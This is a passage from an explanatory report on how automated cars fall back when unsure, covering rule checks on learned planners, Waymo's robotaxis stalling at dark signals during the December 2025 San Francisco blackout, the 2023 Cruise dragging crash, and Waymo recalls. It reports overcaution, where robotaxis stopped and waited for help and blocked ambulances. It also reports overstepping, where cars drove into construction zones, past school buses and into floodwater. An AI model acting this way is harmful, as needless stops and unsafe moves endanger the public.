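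In one of the remaining failures, the car was driving close to the centre line when an oncoming vehicle suddenly changed speed. The last learned trajectory had passed every check, but it left the car where the fallback could not keep a comfortable distance from the other vehicle. SafetyNet checks whether a plan is acceptable, while Simplex checks whether the fallback could still keep the car safe afterwards. A Simplex check that allowed for such a change of speed would have kept the car further from the line.

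### Checking the action or checking for rarity

Visit counts, ensembles and pseudo-counts measure how well the training data cover a situation. Simplex and SafetyNet instead test whether the proposed action looks dangerous, without using the training data, and they fail in different situations than the coverage measures do.

The errors that SafetyNet's rules caught were often in ordinary traffic. The learned planner took corners too tightly and treated buses as if they were about the size of cars. Corners and buses are common in city driving, so a visit count, which measures how often a situation has been seen, might have been high in both cases. The planner had also learned to ignore the right of way at some junctions, as a side effect of artificial changes to its training data. More examples of the same kind would have raised the count without correcting the error.

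A rule check has the opposite weakness, because it can detect only the dangers that its rules and forecasts describe. The table compares how the two checks would probably respond in five cases.

| Case | Rule check on the plan | Rarity check |
|---|---|---|
| The planner cuts a familiar corner | alarm | no alarm |
| A police officer stops traffic at a green light | no alarm, unless a rule covers hand signals | alarm, if the observation includes the gesture |
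| The scene is strange but the plan is good | no alarm | false alarm |
| The plan is good but a forecast is wrong | possible false alarm | no alarm, if the scene is familiar |
| A pedestrian is hidden in a familiar street | no alarm | no alarm |

A rarity check can also respond earlier. The ratio in Hoel's truck rose when the standing vehicle was still 200 metres away. At the truck's speed, Mosaic's two-second check would have covered only 50 metres, less than the truck needed to stop. A Simplex check avoids this problem by calculating the stopping distance instead of looking a fixed time ahead.

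A rule check is likely to raise fewer false alarms, since most unfamiliar scenes do not lead to a dangerous plan. A developer could also combine the two approaches. In an unfamiliar scene, the rule check could assume weaker brakes and less accurate forecasts, so the car would keep larger margins without giving up the learned plan. The labels in NVIDIA's diagram are consistent with a combination like this, but NVIDIA has not explained how the parts work together.

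### Blind spots in shared perception

SafetyNet's planner and its rule-based check both get their list of objects from the same perception system. If that system misses a cyclist, the planner may drive at the cyclist, and the check won't flag the path as unsafe. The check can still be useful in many cases, since the learned models that Seyam and colleagues examined had detected the other vehicle in about 96% of their collisions.

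NVIDIA's classical stack should be less exposed to this problem, because NVIDIA says it has its own perception and planner. But separate programs can fail together if they depend on the same sensors. The CLA has cameras, radar and ultrasonic sensors but no lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Low sun could blind a camera for both stacks at once.

Suppose each stack misses one pedestrian in 1,000. If the misses are independent, both stacks miss the same pedestrian once in a million cases. If half of each stack's misses come from glare that causes both to miss, both miss about once in 2,000 cases, so the second stack prevents only half of the first stack's misses.

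Separate perception also adds false alarms. If each stack detects a nonexistent obstacle once every ten hours, and either can make the car brake, the car will brake unnecessarily about once every five hours. Requiring both to agree would remove most of these false alarms, but then the car would not brake for a pedestrian that only one stack detected.

NVIDIA plans more varied sensors for driverless cars. According to NVIDIA's *Physical AI Takes the Wheel*, its Hyperion 10 design has two main processors, 14 cameras, nine radars and three lidars, so that the car can keep driving if one component fails. Extra sensors help only if the software uses them well. TransFuser++ has lidar but still failed at Fail2Drive's printed walls. A rule that compared the planned path directly with the lidar measurements could have rejected a path through the wall.

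## Robotaxis that stopped or pulled over when unsure

A robotaxi has no driver to override a needless stop, so other road users have to wait until the software or a remote employee ends it. During a power cut in December 2025, Waymo's cars blocked streets in San Francisco while they waited for help. In October 2023, a car run by Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, pulled over after a collision, dragging a pedestrian. In other incidents in 2025 and 2026, Waymo's cars were not cautious enough.

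### The blackout of 20 December 2025

A fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco on a Saturday afternoon. Smart Cities Dive reports that the main outage began at 1:09 p.m. and peaked two hours later at about 130,000 customers. Many traffic lights went dark. Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates passenger services, that 829 of its cars were in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m.

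Waymo designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and take turns to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. In some cases, a car sends Waymo's remote staff a request to confirm that it should proceed, and it stays where it is until someone answers. Answers normally come quickly, but at about 5 p.m. requests began to arrive much faster than usual and answers took longer, so some cars stood waiting at dark junctions. Waymo suspended its ride service at about 5:55 p.m. and told the cars to park or return to their depots. It resumed service the next day in areas that had power.

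SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 reported incidents with automated vehicles between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. The busiest period was from 6 to 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended rides. Three incidents affected the fire department:

- Firefighters reached the burning substation at 2:20 p.m. and had to move a Waymo car that was blocking the way for other crews.
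- A stopped Waymo car held up an ambulance that had set out at 5:14 p.m. It arrived 40 minutes late.
- A Waymo car blocked a street that a fire crew needed to reach another fire. A dispatcher who was on hold with Waymo at 5:45 p.m. was still on hold eight minutes later.

Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on these calls, mostly on hold. The longest call lasted 53 minutes. Waymo cars blocked public transport in seven incidents, delaying one vehicle by 41 minutes. The city says its records understate the problem because staff had more urgent work than writing reports.

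Waymo counted 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the affected area. In more than 96% of them, the car drove on by itself. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority says people had to retrieve cars in at least 63 cases. It also says more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but this is probably the number of stops, since only 829 cars were in the area.

Some of the 1,593 stops had other causes, such as traffic jams. Even if every stop had happened at a dark signal, each during a different crossing, over three quarters of the 7,000 crossings would have involved no long stop. The cars handled most dark signals as intended, but the exceptions still blocked streets.

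### A request for help as the trigger

The trigger in this case was the driving software's request for help from remote staff, rather than a published visit-count rule like those of SPIBB and UBRL. Waymo does not explain in either of its accounts why a car asks for confirmation at one dark signal and not at another.

The Waymo car's fallback was to stop and wait until staff, who were also serving every other waiting car, answered its request for help. In Hoel's simulations, the truck could resume as soon as the networks agreed again.

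Waymo says it introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution in its early deployment, and that they worked well in smaller outages. Staff can now mark a region as having a blackout, which gives cars there more context so they send fewer requests. The company also now gets an automatic alert when requests about dark signals suddenly increase.

Marking a region replaces hundreds of separate human decisions with one. This removes much of the work, but a mistake can then affect every car in the region. During the blackout, for example, police directed traffic by hand at some junctions, so treating the signals there as four-way stops would have been wrong. Checking each junction separately might catch this, whereas a general instruction to proceed more decisively would rely on the car's software to catch it.

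Waymo attributes the delays to the number of requests its cars sent to remote staff. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* reports that outside experts at first suspected that failing mobile networks had cut the cars off from those staff. The high share of cars that eventually drove on suggests that most still had a connection, although some may have done so without help.

### How the queue grows

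A calculation with invented numbers shows why this kind of caution can work for one car but fail for a fleet. Suppose 800 cars each meet a dark signal every three minutes and ask for help at 5% of them. The fleet then meets about 267 signals a minute and sends about 13 requests. If the remote staff can answer ten requests a minute, the queue initially grows by about three cars a minute.

The queue grows more slowly over time because waiting cars do not reach new signals. After half an hour about 80 cars are waiting, and after an hour about 125. The queue levels off at 200 cars, when the 600 cars still moving send exactly ten requests a minute. Each new request then takes 20 minutes to reach the front.

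| Cars in the fleet | Requests per minute at the start | Cars eventually waiting | Eventual wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.7 | almost none | very short |
| 500 | 8.3 | almost none | very short |
| 800 | 13.3 | 200 | 20 minutes |
| 1,200 | 20.0 | 600 | 60 minutes |

With the same staff, the fleet can keep at most 600 cars moving, so every additional car adds one to the queue. A company that tested the rule with 100 or even 500 cars would see almost no delay. A false-alarm rate measured on a single car would not reveal the problem either, because a blackout triggers requests from many cars at the same time.

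Small changes have large effects near the limit. If the cars sent requests at 3% of dark signals instead of 5%, they would send eight a minute and the long queue would disappear. If the rate stayed at 5% but jammed streets made each request harder to judge, so that the staff could answer only eight a minute, the queue would level off at 320 cars instead of 200.

The company could also limit how long a car waits. If each car stopped waiting after two minutes and treated the signal as a four-way stop, no more than about 27 cars would be waiting at once. But some cars would then cross without the check meant to make crossing safer. A car could instead pull over when the time ran out, unless it was already stuck in a jam.

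The calculation leaves out how cars obstruct one another. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith notes in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that some robotaxis were blocking others. Staff may then have to free the cars in a particular order, which is difficult if the system treats every request separately. Smith suspects that poor sorting and assignment of requests may have lengthened the delays beyond what a staff shortage would explain. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo said it had introduced a form of triage.

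### Criticism and regulation

San Francisco's mayor, Daniel Lurie, called Waymo's chief executive during the blackout to get the cars off the road, and later asked the company to be more proactive. The safety researcher Philip Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not appear to have failed, and described the problem as an "operational management failure". Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, told Axios that the blackout was not an edge case, because California often loses power.

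Both criticisms fit the evidence. The cars had encountered dark signals before, and a visit count for a single dark junction might have been high. This time, unusually, hundreds of cars encountered them within the same few hours, which no individual car could observe. The company could see this from the requests, but the automatic alert came only after the blackout.

Koopman is also concerned about earthquakes, which could damage roads and communications as well as the power supply. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Koopman argues that regulators should require proof that companies can handle an earthquake. Law professor Matthew Wansley has called for simulated emergencies involving companies and officials. San Francisco wants the state to require emergency plans that become more demanding as a company's fleet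 grows. The queue example supports this, since a plan that works for 500 cars can fail for 800.

Outsiders cannot repeat the calculation with real figures. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that Waymo withheld the number of stops at a CPUC conference on 9 January. The company released it three weeks later. At the March hearing, Waymo apologised for the disruption but would not say how long its cars had blocked traffic, how many remote operators it had for each car, or when it would increase their capacity.

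The CPUC has not yet made a specific rule in response to the episode. CPUC's *Track 1A Decision* (2026), a proposed decision from September, covers matters such as permits, exemptions and airports, but does not list stops during blackouts among its issues. The proceeding remains open. In August, CPUC staff approved Waymo's updated passenger safety plan as part of an expansion in California.

California has also required companies with driverless cars, since 1 July 2026, to maintain a dedicated phone line for emergency officials and equip each car with a two-way voice link, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. Waymo already had a hotline in December 2025, but nobody answered it quickly. Another bill, SB 1246, would set emergency standards for remote operators and for technicians sent to the scene. Conklin (2026), in *Robotaxi bill strengthens emergency responses, empowers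 cities*, reported in August that the bill was awaiting a vote in the State Assembly.

Even after Waymo's changes, its cars contributed to severe traffic jams during San Francisco's Fourth of July celebrations in 2026. According to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026), Lurie then asked for statewide standards for automated vehicles during major events and emergencies.

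### The Cruise crash of October 2023

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian at a junction in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi in the next lane. The robotaxi braked but hit her, then stopped. It then tried to pull over with the woman underneath, dragging her about 20 feet (six metres) and reaching 7.7 mph (12 km/h). She survived with serious injuries.

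The law firm Quinn Emanuel investigated the crash for Cruise, which published the findings in January 2024 with a technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent. The car had registered a collision but misclassified it as a side impact. The software responded to side impacts by pulling over to clear the lane. If the car had recognised a frontal collision with a pedestrian, it should have stayed where it was.

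The woman's feet and lower legs were visible to a camera on the left side of the car until it stopped, but the software did not correctly identify or track them. The car ended its manoeuvre because it registered a mismatch between the speeds of its wheels, rather than because it had detected a person. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have noticed some kind of impact and checked before driving on.

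The trigger therefore worked in that the car detected the collision and abandoned its trip. But the car chose the wrong fallback because it relied on the same faulty picture of the scene. Pulling over is often better than blocking a lane, as the San Francisco blackout showed, but it requires the car to move safely when its information may be wrong.

A car can choose between pulling over and staying in its lane by comparing the expected harm of each. If dragging someone is 1,000 times as bad as leaving the car in the lane, to use an invented figure, pulling over is better only when the chance that someone is under the car is below about one in 1,000. A car that has just hit something it cannot identify should seldom estimate the chance to be that low. It could stay in place until remote staff have examined the camera images, although in a blackout the request might join a long queue.

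Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars in November 2023 and changed how the cars responded to this type of collision. California had already suspended the company's driverless permits in October, partly because of the danger and partly because Cruise had not properly disclosed the dragging. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

### What a minimal risk condition requires

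The 2021 edition of SAE J3016, the standard that sets out the levels of driving automation, defines a minimal risk condition as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. A Level 4 system must be able to reach this condition without human help, but the standard does not specify where the car must stop. Depending on the circumstances, it may stop in its lane or move out of traffic first.

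Smith has argued for four years that the definition needs a minimum standard. Smith would classify a car as Level 4 if it keeps moving safely or reaches a minimal risk condition while waiting for help. If it pauses in a traffic lane where a human driver would not, Level 3 may be more accurate. A Level 3 system drives but relies on a person to take over when prompted. Smith also warned after the blackout that the standard may rename the concept "mitigated risk condition", which would guarantee even less.

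Most of the stops in the blackout may not have been minimal risk conditions. The term applies when a trip should not continue, but a car that stops to request confirmation is meant to continue. A standard that regulates only stops that end a trip would therefore not cover the waiting that caused much of the trouble.

UN Regulation No. 157, in force since 2021, sets more specific rules for cars that drive themselves on motorways while a driver remains available. If the driver does not respond to a request to take over, the car must turn on its hazard lights and slow to a stop, normally braking at no more than 4 m/s². That limit equals the braking rate of Hoel's simulated truck and is half that of Mosaic's emergency stop. Amendments agreed in 2022 allow these systems to change lanes, so a car can leave a busy lane before stopping.

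In January 2026, a UN working party approved a draft of a broader regulation that also covers driverless vehicles and sent it to the UN forum that adopts vehicle rules. The draft relies heavily on manufacturers making a documented case that their system is safe, instead of prescribing one manoeuvre for every situation. The United States is not a party to the agreement under which countries apply UN Regulations, so neither regulation would directly bind Waymo in San Francisco.

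California's 2018 regulations define a minimal risk condition as a low-risk operating condition that the vehicle automatically resorts to when its driving system fails or a human driver does not take over when asked. Like J3016, this definition does not specify how far the car must be from moving traffic or how long it may remain in that condition. The CPUC separately requires companies to report stops of at least two minutes in which a car cannot proceed without outside help. Waymo's figure of 1,593 comes from this reporting rule, which does not limit the number of such stops.

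A stop can meet every one of these definitions and still block an ambulance. A stricter rule could require the car to leave the lane whenever possible, but the Cruise crash shows that the rule would need an exception for collisions in which someone might be under the car.

### School buses and floodwater

Rules meant to keep a car from blocking others can also make it move when it should stay stopped. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, describes cars that stopped for a school bus and then drove on while its lights were still flashing or its stop arm was out. Waymo had programmed the cars to avoid obstructing buses and other priority vehicles. After an August 2025 software release changed how the cars predicted other vehicles' behaviour, some wrongly calculated that they were in the bus's way and moved off to clear its path.

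Waymo links 12 traffic citations to this error and reports no collisions. In November 2025, it updated the software so that staying stopped for a school bus takes priority over getting out of the way. A month later, other robotaxis caused problems by staying stopped at unlit traffic signals. A general instruction to wait longer or to clear the road sooner would fix one of these problems and worsen the other.

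On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car on a road with a 40 mph limit detected floodwater that might be too deep to cross. It slowed down but kept going, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Better detection would not have been enough, because the car had already recognised the danger. Slowing down was too weak a response, since a car that enters deep water at a lower speed can still lose control.

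Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles. As an interim remedy, it used weather information and map changes to keep cars away from faster roads when and where the risk of flooding was high. This kind of restriction helps keep a car out of the unfamiliar situation, so the car does not have to find a safe response on the spot. It also removes service in places that may turn out to be dry.

### Withdrawal from the freeways

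Construction zones caused the most serious restrictions on Waymo in 2026. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists six events in Phoenix in April in which cars drove past ramp-closure signs into planned freeway works. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. Waymo says the cars may have failed to recognise the construction zone, given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both.

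The second cause means that caution about one danger led the cars into another. Simply braking with fast freeway traffic behind would also be hard to justify, but driving through a construction zone at speed endangers the workers there.

The events also came in groups. Five of the Phoenix entries happened on one day, and all seven in the Bay Area happened on another. Cars with the same software are likely to misread the same layout in the same way, so after one car makes a mistake, others will probably repeat it until the company changes the software or closes the route. A human driver who misses a closure sign usually does not make the next driver more likely to miss it.

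Waymo restricted freeway driving after the May events and recalled 3,871 vehicles. The new software was supposed to recognise construction zones better, give them more priority and slow the car when it detected that it might be in one. Slowing down before the car is certain resembles the gradual response in Hoel's work. Waymo began installing the update on 16 June and started to return cars to freeways on 25 June.

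The remedy did not solve the problem. On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280. A video in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter) shows an officer swerving in front of the car to slow it down.

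California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. A DMV spokesperson says in KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'* that the incidents had continued despite earlier restrictions and fixes. The ban will last until Waymo shows it has corrected the faults. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) reports that Waymo also temporarily restricted freeway driving in its other markets. The company stressed that the encounters on Route 101 had caused no injuries or collisions, and it kept operating on ordinary streets.

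On 18 November, a week after the ban took effect, Waymo paused its San Francisco service during a storm. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reports that several cars had again obstructed city streets, causing traffic jams, because they could not navigate the flooding. Refusing to enter deep water is sensible, but the car then needs a recovery manoeuvre like AutoAgent0's.
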